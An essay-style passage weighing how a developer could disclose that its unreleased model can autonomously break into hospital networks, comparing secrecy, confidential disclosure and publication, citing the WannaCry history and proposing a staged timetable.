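Suppose that on 1 March a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into most hospital networks without human help by exploiting flaws in widely used software. Open models are seven months behind, so anyone will be able to do the same by about 1 October.

If the company tells nobody, attackers learn nothing from it, rivals have no new goal to pursue, and the company has time to improve its filters. But hospitals will be just as vulnerable in October as they were in March, and attacks could come sooner if someone steals the weights. Nobody outside the company can correct it if it has misjudged the danger.

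Alternatively, it could tell government testers and the software makers in confidence on 3 March. Google's security team normally gives software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the same deadline would end on 1 June. Hospitals would then have four months to install the repairs. The government could also ask other developers to check whether their own models have the same ability.

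Confidential disclosure fails if officials keep the flaw secret so they can use it. The US National Security Agency knew about a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying. It told Microsoft only after hackers had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when criminals used the stolen tool in an attack that forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The developer should therefore tell the software makers directly rather than rely on an intelligence agency to pass on the warning.

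The third option is to publish everything on 3 March. This would reach small clinics that nobody had thought to contact, and independent experts could check whether the company was exaggerating to advertise its model. It would also tell criminals about the flaws three months before the repairs were ready. The repairs also reveal the flaws, as the Firefox attacks showed, so the software makers would have to send them to hospitals before showing anyone the code.

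The company can combine these options. In March it could announce that its model is dangerous to hospitals and give the technical details only to the software makers. It could publish the flaws and its test results once most hospitals had installed the repairs, and keep the weights secret throughout. Rivals would learn in March that such a model was possible, but six months of preparation is worth that.

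This timetable works for software flaws because software makers can repair them. If the model had instead found an easier way to make a dangerous virus, no update could protect people by June. The method should stay secret for years, but the companies that make DNA to order would need to know immediately which orders to refuse.
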